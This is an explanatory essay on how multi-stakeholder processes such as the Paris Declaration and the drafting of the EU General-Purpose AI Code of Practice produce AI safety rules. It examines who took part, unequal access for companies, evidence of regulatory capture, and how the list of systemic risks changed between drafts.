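# Multi-stakeholder processes for AI safety principles, and their use in risk-based regulation

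## What multi-stakeholder processes produce and what regulators need

In a multi-stakeholder process, companies, academics, civil society groups and often governments jointly shape a text or a test. In AI safety, the texts set out how developers should look for and handle dangers in their models, and the tests let outsiders compare models. Nearly all of this output is voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to build on it, so it also matters to people who never signed it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, a company can rely on a code of practice (a voluntary set of commitments and measures) to show that it has met certain legal duties.

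A multi-stakeholder process differs from other ways of setting rules in who writes the text. A developer writes its own safety framework, the published document describing how it will judge and handle severe risks from its models, and can rewrite it alone. In an ordinary public consultation, an authority writes the text, anyone may comment, and the authority decides what to keep. A treaty binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, has used a treaty and a multi-stakeholder process side by side. Thomas Schneider, who had chaired its committee on AI, explained the arrangement in a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, recorded in IGF's *Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024). The Council's convention on AI obliges states to have some working mechanism for finding risks to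 human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A separate, non-binding document sets out a method for finding these risks, and the Council worked on it with standards bodies and hundreds of experts from civil society, universities and business.

Governments also issue non-binding joint statements. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026) asked for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed it, but no companies did.

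The Paris Declaration, which followed seven weeks later, differs from other texts of this kind because companies signed it alongside heads of government. The first-day list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments, ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) and four civil society signatories. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom were new, while the company Sakana AI and all the civil society names were missing. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch version includes verification among the urgent priorities. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not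 sign.

### The texts so far

The Paris signatories were adding to a body of principles and commitments that had been growing for seven years. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and later revised them to account for more advanced systems. In 2023 the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers. By the end of 2024 the OECD was helping the G7 build a reporting framework for the code. The OECD analyst Lucia Russo said at the IGF session that this was needed because such a code can be high-level and companies need to know what following it means in practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made the Frontier Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish safety frameworks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) followed on 10 July 2025.

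By late 2026, multi-stakeholder processes had produced outputs ranging from broad principles to codes with some legal standing. Besides the EU Code, there is a newer code on marking AI-generated content, whose signatories may get what the European Commission describes as a streamlined way to show compliance. The processes have also produced shared benchmarks, each a fixed set of test items with a scoring method. The scarcest outputs are harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from the European standards bodies. A company that follows one gets a presumption that it has complied with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard under the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. The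 Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The EU Code is the nearest substitute, but following it does not give a company the same presumption.

### Six links from a principle to a legal consequence

These texts differ most in how far they turn a good intention into something a court could apply. This takes six steps, and the ability to switch a model off can serve as an example for all of them.

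1. A principle is a general statement of what developers should aim for, with no test of whether they did it. The leaders who signed the September call wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".
2. A commitment is a promise by a named organisation to do a stated thing. In Paris, developers promised to build in a way of stopping any model they control, even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use.
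3. A measure is a specific action that carries out the commitment and that someone can check. Suppose that once a quarter a developer orders a full stop of a model in internal use while an outside observer watches.
4. A metric is the quantity the observer records, here the number of minutes between the order and the halt of the last running copy.
5. A threshold is the level at which a duty begins. Say it is ten minutes.
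6. The legal consequence is what the law attaches to crossing that level. A developer that needs more than ten minutes must take the model out of internal use until it passes a repeat drill, and a regulator can fine it for carrying on.

The declaration stops at the second step. The last four steps are only an illustration, and nobody in Paris agreed to anything like them. A developer could honour the declaration with a well-rehearsed drill or with a paragraph in an internal manual, and an outsider could not tell from the text which one counts.

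Lawmakers can also fix the last link in the chain, the legal consequence, while leaving the middle links empty, much as the Paris signatories fixed only the first two. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop a model and place it on the market) of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in hours. It also requires them to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which they can do only if someone has written the protocols. The interesting work for a multi-stakeholder process is to fill in these middle links.

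### Duties that grow with risk

The legal consequences discussed here come from risk-based regulation, which is law that imposes heavier duties as risk rises. Russo defined it similarly at the IGF session, as duties proportionate to the level of risk each system brings. The moderator, Timea Suto of the International Chamber of Commerce, remarked that governance frameworks everywhere claim to be risk-based but that there is little agreement on what the term means.

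Some of the confusion comes from using "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably. A hazard is a source or situation with the potential to cause harm. A harm is the damage itself. Risk, in the AI Act's definition, is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For example, an AI agent that can break into computer networks is a hazard. If it causes a hospital to lose its patient records for a week, that loss is a harm. The risk depends on how likely the loss is and how bad it would be, and it changes with things outside the agent, such as who has access to it, what the developer monitors and how well the hospital keeps its backups. A test of the agent's hacking skill measures the hazard, which is one input to an estimate of risk, but people often report the result as if it were the whole estimate.

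Schneider made a related point about engines, similar versions of which go into cars, aircraft and tanks. Countries regulate engines through thousands of norms for vehicles, drivers, roads and liability rather than a single law, because the danger depends on where the engine is used. The AI Act likewise sorts AI systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, and the dates below come from European Parliament Research.

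| Level | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of faces from the internet | A ban | February 2025; December 2026 for a ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
| High risk | CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Detailed requirements, and proof of meeting them before sale | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
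| Limited risk | Generators of synthetic images or text | Transparency, such as marking the output | August 2026, with an extension to December for some generators already on sale |
| Minimal risk | Most other systems | No specific duties | – |

The late dates in the second row are evidence of how much a regulator can depend on texts that other bodies write. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, and one reason they gave was that the standards were not ready.

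General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because one model can fall into all four rows. The Act therefore has separate rules for them, which depend on capability. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though the duties are lighter for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties apply from August 2025, and the power to fine providers for breaking them applies from August 2026.

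The AI Act uses hazard as a proxy for risk when it defines systemic risk. In the amended text, available in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This choice is understandable because capability is easier to observe than the probability of a catastrophe. But the definition is relative, so as the most advanced models improve, a model could in principle stop meeting it without having become any safer.

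### What a regulator has to find in the text

A regulator who wants to rest a duty on a text that others wrote needs five things from it.

1. A defined scope. No one can enforce a duty on "frontier models" until it is clear which models those are, and whether the duty covers internal use or only release.
2. A way to check. Someone other than the company must be able to establish whether it complied. If the check is a test, the test needs validity, the degree to which it measures what its users take it to measure. A quick stop in an announced drill may reveal little about a stop in an emergency.
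3. A level that triggers a duty. Without one, a metric is a published number on which nobody has to act.
4. A reason for that level. A company facing a fine will ask why the limit is ten minutes and not thirty. If the drafters left no reasoning behind, outsiders also cannot tell evidence from regulatory capture, the bending of rules towards the interests of the firms they are meant to govern.
5. A way to update. A limit that made sense for one generation of models can be trivial or impossible for the next.

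European lawmakers put part of this list into the AI Act. Under Article 56 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office (the Commission's arm for supervising AI) and a board of member states "shall aim to ensure" that codes of practice state their objectives and contain commitments or measures. Codes should cover the types and sources of systemic risk, and their procedures for managing it must be proportionate to its severity and probability. Participants should report regularly on what they did and the results. The AI Office is to encourage revision, particularly as standards emerge. These provisions cover scope and updating, and partly cover checking. On numbers, the article mentions key performance indicators only "as appropriate", and it has no provision for codes to name or justify a level that triggers a duty.

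The Paris Declaration does worse on the same list, as might be expected of a text about two pages long. It doesn't define a frontier model. It gives independent evaluators a role "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer that admits no evaluators today could argue that it need not start. It sets no shared risk limits and so gives no reasons for them. Stanciuc noted the lack of limits when reporting the verdict of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the text lacks teeth. The signatories want evaluation methods to keep pace with the models, but they set no date for a review. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, added that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

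On who should fill these gaps, the declaration commits its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The companies and governments involved therefore left the authorities to set the standards, or at least to decide which ones count. Similarly, the text of the EU Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu states that adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

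It is fairly settled that anyone can write a principle and that only a public authority can fine companies for missing a numerical threshold. The open question is which steps in between a voluntary process can supply and which need a public authority. Companies know their own systems best and may be the only ones able to design a workable shutdown drill, but they also gain the most from an easy one. The threshold is a harder case, because choosing ten minutes over thirty requires both technical knowledge and a judgement about how much danger other people should have to live with.

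## Choosing participants: companies, academics, civil society and governments

Before discussions begin, the convener, the body that calls a multi-stakeholder process together and sets its terms, has to decide who will take part. The European AI Office convened the process for the EU Code, and its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) sets out the terms in detail. These terms deserve a close look because companies and campaigners later attacked the same arrangement from opposite sides.

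### The convener's choices

The AI Office admitted model providers, firms that build products on other companies' models, trade associations, civil society groups, rightsholders (such as authors and publishers) and academics, but on different terms. A provider had to operate in the EU or have taken genuine steps towards doing so. A civil society group needed an establishment or physical presence there and had to show that it represented a wider group of people. The Office encouraged groups that represented only themselves to work through one that represented others. Academics and expert organisations could come from anywhere, and individual experts took part in their own name, not their employer's.

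The Office justified the presence rule by saying that the Code affects civil society groups only if they are in the EU. That is reasonable for copyright but less convincing for large-scale risks, which extend beyond the EU.

The more important choice is who drafts the text. The Office kept the companies out of this role by appointing independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. These experts had to turn everyone's comments into successive drafts. Euronews (2024) reported that the selection was difficult because the Office had to weigh expertise against candidates' interests and the EU's usual concern for national and gender balance, while many leading AI safety experts lived outside the EU.

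Candidates for chair could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the Code. The Office said it "might" publish the declarations of those it appointed. The call contains no similar duty for academics who only took part. Organisations had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of groups that try to influence its institutions.

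Nobody was paid, including the chairs, who had to be available every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods. Unpaid participation is harder for small charities than for companies. A company's policy officer attends as part of a salaried job, while someone at a charity with two staff has to drop other work.

Participants saw the text early and could comment on it in online meetings or in writing within two weeks. Providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs in every drafting round, and most of the later dispute was about these workshops.

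### What each group brings and wants

Companies have inside knowledge, such as how a model behaved in internal tests or what a safeguard costs to run. They also pay to meet whatever requirements are agreed, so they have a fair claim to be heard and a reason to argue for weaker requirements. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators need the expertise.

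But the companies don't all want the same rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the published positions of five large developers in November 2026.

| Company | Government's role in releases | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe | Assessors with safeguards for their independence, such as random assignment |
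| OpenAI | The existing US Center for AI Standards and Innovation becomes the main testing body; no position on whether it could halt a release | Independent audits under state laws |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to an industry-funded body that the government supervises; no discretionary power to block | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023 paper) | A regulator licenses the deployment of models, and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
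| Meta | No review before release; companies give the government partly trained models and technical staff | No mention of external audits |

A convener who reserves one seat for "industry" is therefore choosing among these positions, perhaps without noticing. The choice would affect how much anyone can check. For example, a developer that wrote itself a very weak process and followed it would pass an audit of whether it had followed its own process.

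Academics supply evidence, build tests and review other people's work. They also often chair these processes because they look neutral. How neutral they are depends partly on who pays for their research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers reported funding from large technology companies. This is a lower bound, since it misses funding that authors didn't acknowledge.

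An earlier study used a broader definition of financial ties and a different set of papers. It found that 59% of papers on ethical and societal questions in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. The broader definition is more useful to a convener because an expert's former employer doesn't appear in a paper's acknowledgements.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can also shape research without compromising any individual researcher. A company can publish its favourable internal studies and withhold the others, or refuse outsiders the data they need. It can also fund researchers who sincerely hold views that suit it, without interfering in their work.

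Study design matters too, as research on social media shows. Meta published a study of benefits to well-being that used a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1), while its joint studies with academics on the 2020 US election used stricter corrections. Under these, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who stayed off the platform wasn't significant (p = 0.076 after correction), though it would have passed the test used for well-being. The ban on financial interests for the EU Code's chairs doesn't solve this problem, because an impartial chair can still end up relying on slanted evidence.

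Disclosure of industry ties is patchy, even in work meant for policymakers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a policy article for not disclosing the for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta.

Civil society groups represent people who will live with the systems but neither build nor sell them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents on responsible AI and found five reasons for involving such people: to shift some decision power, understand how a system works in its social setting, foresee risks, build understanding and trust, and allow public scrutiny. The documents mostly concern building AI systems, but the reasons also apply to writing rules. Kallina and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that most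 academic projects involving outsiders gave them no say over the core objectives, a warning that may apply to rule-writing too.

Civil society groups' interests vary as much as those of the companies. In the EU Code process, writers' organisations wanted to know which books had gone into training data, while rights groups wanted mandatory checks for discrimination. Both were short of staff. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl, reports an unnamed non-profit employee's impression that Big Tech had more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. The investigation also found that many groups had just one or two people following the whole process.

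Governments can give a text legal force, but they also have their own interests, so a convener that is part of a government isn't neutral. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would create no "extra burden". Foreign governments may also try to influence the process, as the US Mission to the EU did when it later sent a letter opposing the Code.

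Conflicts of interest can also arise in government. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of an AI envoy. Transparency International EU objects to the envoy's board positions and his shares in AI companies (*TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The inquiry shows why a convener's appointees should also declare their interests, though it is not a finding against him.

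### The dispute over access to the EU Code

Thirteen appointed experts drafted the EU Code, and some 1,000 participants could give them feedback, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that large technology firms had structural advantages over other participants, citing named and anonymous interviews and confidential lobbying papers.

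Their case centres on the workshops for providers. The reported list of invited organisations included fifteen US companies, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations had to rely on working group meetings and crowded plenaries (meetings of all participants). They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for their favourites, and the AI Office would normally consider the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or type comments during a meeting. Sometimes the deadline to request a speaking slot on a document passed before the document was released. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them at that stage that only minor changes were still possible.

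A Commission spokesperson quoted by Kroet replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call, in which it promised providers an additional channel from the start.

The European Commission had already published a better defence in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), where it explained that providers are the main addressees of the Code under Article 56 of the AI Act, so they should be able to discuss its content directly with the chairs. This is a sensible reason to talk to them, because drafters who never speak to the companies may well write measures that no company can carry out.

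This doesn't fully explain the workshops, though. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before the chairs had released a draft, when a conversation can still influence which problems the draft addresses. By then, providers and other participants had all been able to answer a written consultation and attend an online kick-off meeting. The agenda also went beyond technical matters to copyright, which authors and publishers know at least as much about as AI companies do.

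Publishing what happened in the workshops would have helped. The AI Office had promised minutes to all participants, and the European Commission repeated the promise in December, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory the following spring that participants hadn't received any. Even prompt minutes would have given limited information, because the Commission planned to keep them "high-level" and held the discussions under the Chatham House rule, which lets people report what someone said but not who said it. For example, a writers' group could have learned that providers disliked a copyright measure without finding out which providers objected.

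Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, made the opposite complaint in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They wrote after the first draft that providers made up only about 4% of participants and had a single designated group for engaging with the chairs, and that the chairs leaned heavily towards academia. They also pointed to Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite providers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas other groups may "support" the process. They concluded that the drafters should give providers a more prominent role. Google similarly complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

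The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Four per cent of 1,000 participants is about 40, and the Observatory's figures imply a list of a little over 30 providers. A provider could therefore be one of a few dozen participants in a workshop with the chairs, while a civil society group was one of hundreds in an online meeting that took ten questions. Headcount is a poor measure of access in a process like this, where participants didn't vote and the chairs drafted the text. The legal argument is stronger because Article 56 does treat providers differently, but it doesn't provide for their discussions to be private or to come earlier than everyone else's.

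The critics on both sides also worried about the consultants. The AI Office had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. Padova and Thess thought it would be a problem if consultants screened submissions and drew conclusions from them. According to the Observatory's sources, the consultants did review or summarise some of the written input.

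Wavestone had helped Microsoft sell its AI assistant to French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers, and the think tank counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the Observatory consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. It would help to know who summarised which submissions and whether anyone checked the summaries against the originals.

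### From access to influence

Unequal access gives some participants an advantage in the process, but it doesn't show that they changed the text, or that they made it worse. Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. By this definition, a bad rule that officials produced without industry influence isn't capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good rule.

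The best evidence that companies influenced the EU Code concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the mandatory list of systemic risks to the optional one, and the third draft moved it. On copyright, the companies objected to a duty of due diligence on datasets obtained from others, and the third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information.

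A match between a request and an outcome suggests influence, but there are other explanations. The AI Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and weak models can discriminate too, so a careful lawyer might have moved discrimination off the list without being asked. The Commission was also keen on lighter rules, which could have led to the same changes. The letter from the US Mission probably can't explain them, because the third draft came out on 11 March and Bloomberg reported the letter at the end of April. The identical wording, which the Observatory takes as proof of coordination, could have come from a shared source such as a trade association.

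The argument about the workshops also has a gap, because the papers with the identical wording went to EU member states. The clearest evidence of lobbying therefore involves national governments, which the companies could have lobbied even if the AI Office had never held a workshop for them.

To find out whether companies got their way more often than other participants, someone would have to count the requests that failed as well as those that succeeded. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. A researcher could list the requests in them, sort them by type of participant and compare how often the next draft adopted each group's requests. At least one company, Meta, didn't get everything it wanted and refused to sign.

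Research on US rulemaking shows why such a count is useful. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Love on 854 federal rules. When agencies cited a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. An acknowledgement in an official document is therefore weak evidence of influence.

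Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 US government dockets about AI. At equal length, comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. So businesses did not overwhelm regulators with technical information in these comments, contrary to one common theory of capture. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was still in preprint form, meaning that no journal or conference had yet accepted it after peer review.

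The finding is limited because more citations don't make a comment more persuasive, and the study doesn't cover meetings, campaign donations or phone calls. Other research that Tran and colleagues cite finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If firms get that influence without offering more evidence in their written comments, a convener should worry more about the meetings around the written consultation than about the consultation itself.

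The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also gave most weight to less visible routes of influence. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which includes steering what policymakers discuss and setting default measurements and standards. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence on academics, and nine mentioned control over information. Interviews like these show where informed people suspect influence, but they don't measure how much there is.

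Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of 27 capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, but did not try to measure how far capture occurs. They also write that the EU Code grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reaches the milder conclusion that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent" and that the Code leaves providers considerable discretion.

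So far, the evidence for unequal access is solid, largely because the AI Office's own documents show it. Influence on particular provisions is likely but unproven. To call the result capture, one would also have to show that it harmed the public, for instance by letting through discrimination that a mandatory check would have caught.

A company's stated position can't establish whether it is seeking regulatory capture, because capture can produce either strict or weak rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that industry as a rule acquires regulation and has it run "primarily for its benefit". In the classic version, established firms want strict rules that keep newcomers out. Later scholars added the case in which firms want weak rules or none. A cynic can therefore read Anthropic's support for a powerful agency and Meta's opposition to pre-release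 review as equally self-serving. The test of a rule is whether it would reduce risk at a reasonable cost, whoever asked for it.

Towards the end of the process, the Commission gave a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, and Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a non-profit. If they are right, this gave the companies another kind of power, and it was more serious than the workshops because the call had announced the workshops to everyone but had not mentioned private previews.

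Nemitz and Oueslati also explain why the Commission might have done it. Some officials had come to measure the Code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, so a company could get a weaker text by threatening not to sign. They think the Commission underestimated its bargaining position. It could give the Code general validity without those signatures, and a company that refused to sign would still have to prove its compliance with the Act in some other way, at greater expense.

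### Standards committees and advisory bodies

The imbalance is more visible in standard-setting. The European standards bodies write AI standards through a committee called JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members, of whom 55% came from companies (54) or consultancies (24) and 9% from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four members each.

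Headcount is a better measure of influence here than it was for the EU Code, because the members write the text themselves. A large firm can also take part in several countries at once, through the national committees that feed into the European one. Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. Interviewees described seemingly independent experts who backed the same point and later turned out to work for the same companies. The figures are nearly two years old and cover only the members whom a campaign group could identify, so the exact shares may have changed. Even so, companies have a larger presence in this body than they had in drafting the EU Code, and its texts have a stronger legal effect.

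The AI Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, instead has one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the forum elected Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society group, to two-year terms. This arrangement prevents either side from running the meetings alone and, at least for now, keeps the largest developers from speaking for all of business.

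The Forum only advises, however, and sharing the role of chair is easier in a body that doesn't draft the rules. At the same meeting, the members adopted rules of procedure and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for advice. There is no record yet of what happens when the two chairs disagree.

### Signs of a lopsided process

An outsider can't sit in on the meetings but can check a fair amount from published documents and a few emails to participants.

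- Compare the dates on which each group first met the drafters or saw a text. A few weeks' head start can matter more than extra seats.
- Ask whether minutes of private meetings came out before the next deadline for comments. If they appear only after the final text, nobody can answer what the others said.
- Look at how long small organisations had to respond, and whether they could read a document before asking to speak about it.
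- Pick the provisions that became weaker between drafts and look for a published reason. If the drafters gave a good one, it matters little that a company had asked for the change. Silence, combined with wording from a company's own paper, is more suspicious.
- Check the clients of consultants and the funders of academics, including those who only summarise comments or supply evidence. Declarations by the chairs cover a small part of the people involved.
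- Find out what happens when someone threatens to leave. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, walked out of the EU Code process and the drafting went on. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the big providers' signatures the Code would be "a joke". When only one group can sink a text by leaving, it has bargaining power that no list of participants will show.

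## Drafting the text and settling disagreements

Participants in a multi-stakeholder process rarely want the same text, so someone has to decide whose wording to use. For the EU Code, the independent chairs and vice-chairs decided. They published three drafts and explained in notes to the second and third what they had changed and why, so outsiders can follow much of the argument.

### Four versions in eight months

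After the call for participants, the AI Office held a consultation that closed in September 2024 and drew 427 submissions. Four working groups started in October. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern all providers of general-purpose models. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it.

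Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out in November 2024. It was deliberately light on detail, with boxes of open questions where the chairs had not yet decided. For example, they asked what makes an outside evaluator suitable while the evaluation industry is still immature. Questions like this help small organisations, which can answer from experience without having to analyse finished legal text. Participants had until noon on 28 November to comment, and they sent 354 submissions.

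The chairs published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December, only three weeks after that deadline. They warned that an unchanged passage was not necessarily settled, as they might not have got to it yet. If a comment led to no change, participants therefore couldn't tell whether it had been rejected or not yet considered.

The notes on changes were more helpful. The first draft required companies to give the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents objected that company lawyers might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement and published the objection so that others could challenge it.

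The second draft drew 336 submissions. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, reduced the number of commitments from 21 to 18 and dropped the key performance indicators, which would have tracked whether companies carried out each measure. One indicator had been the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and noted that some stakeholders had misread the indicators as compulsory.

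Other parts of the Code became stricter. Under the second draft, signatories only had to "understand what constitutes undue delay" in reporting a serious incident. The third draft set deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, after stakeholders asked for clear timelines. It also extended how long companies must keep incident records from 12 months to 36, because stakeholders found 12 too short.

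The final text came out on 10 July 2025, although the AI Act had called for it by 2 May. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) counts three earlier versions. The chairs' notes had also mentioned a fourth draft, which the public never saw. The last round is the hardest to follow. It took more than fourteen weeks from the deadline for comments. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had announced extra workshops, including some for civil society, and a few US companies reportedly saw the late text in private.

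The final safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has no notes on changes. In an opening statement, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not identify them. Readers have to compare the final chapter with the March text line by line to find what changed, and then guess the reasons.

### The list of systemic risks

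Much of the argument was over the list of risks that signatories must always treat as systemic and the duty to let outsiders test a model before its release.

| Version | Risks always treated as systemic | Discrimination | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the list | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts |
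| December 2024 | Five: automated AI research becomes part of loss of human oversight | On the list, except for deliberate misuse | Only if the provider can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
| March 2025 | Four: discrimination drops out | Optional | For every systemic risk the provider identifies, from November 2025, unless a comparable model is already on the market |
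| July 2025 | The same four | Not on the list, but providers must examine risks to fundamental rights | Much as in March, without the delayed start |

In November the chairs asked participants what makes a risk systemic. A month later they published their own criteria in a draft of the Code, including how fast the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it and whether a model provider can assess it. The draft kept discrimination on its list of systemic risks. In a box added to the draft, the AI Office said the list might belong in official guidelines instead, because the legal term "systemic risk" has to mean the same for all providers, including those that never sign the Code.

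The third draft made assessing the risk of discrimination optional, as Google and Microsoft had asked. The chairs said they had limited the mandatory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They said the risks they removed were serious but "better addressed" through other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

The first reason has a basis in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The second is weaker because it would also apply to risks that stayed on the list. For example, the Act bans certain manipulative techniques, and the chairs referred to the Commission's guidelines on those bans when they described the risk of manipulation.

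Objections came within weeks. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports a letter to Commissioner Virkkunen from Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who helped lead the work on it. They complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", and said the negotiators had never intended this. They called it undemocratic to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice and urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

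A group of civil society organisations and researchers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19, sent Virkkunen a letter of their own, *Civil society's urgent warning*. They responded to three arguments for the change:

- The chairs had wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights and child abuse material in any meaningful way, so existing practice was a poor guide to what the law requires.
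- Some people held that such risks arise mainly when another company builds a product on the model. The signatories answered that they also depend on how the provider trains and fine-tunes the model, and that the Act makes providers responsible whatever duties others have.
- On the legal definition, they argued that a risk can be systemic because of a model's reach or its effects on fundamental rights, and that the chairs had read the condition about high-impact capabilities too narrowly.

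They also pointed out that, as a side effect, outside evaluators under the third draft would examine only the risks a provider had selected. A company that left discrimination off its list would therefore also avoid independent testing for it.

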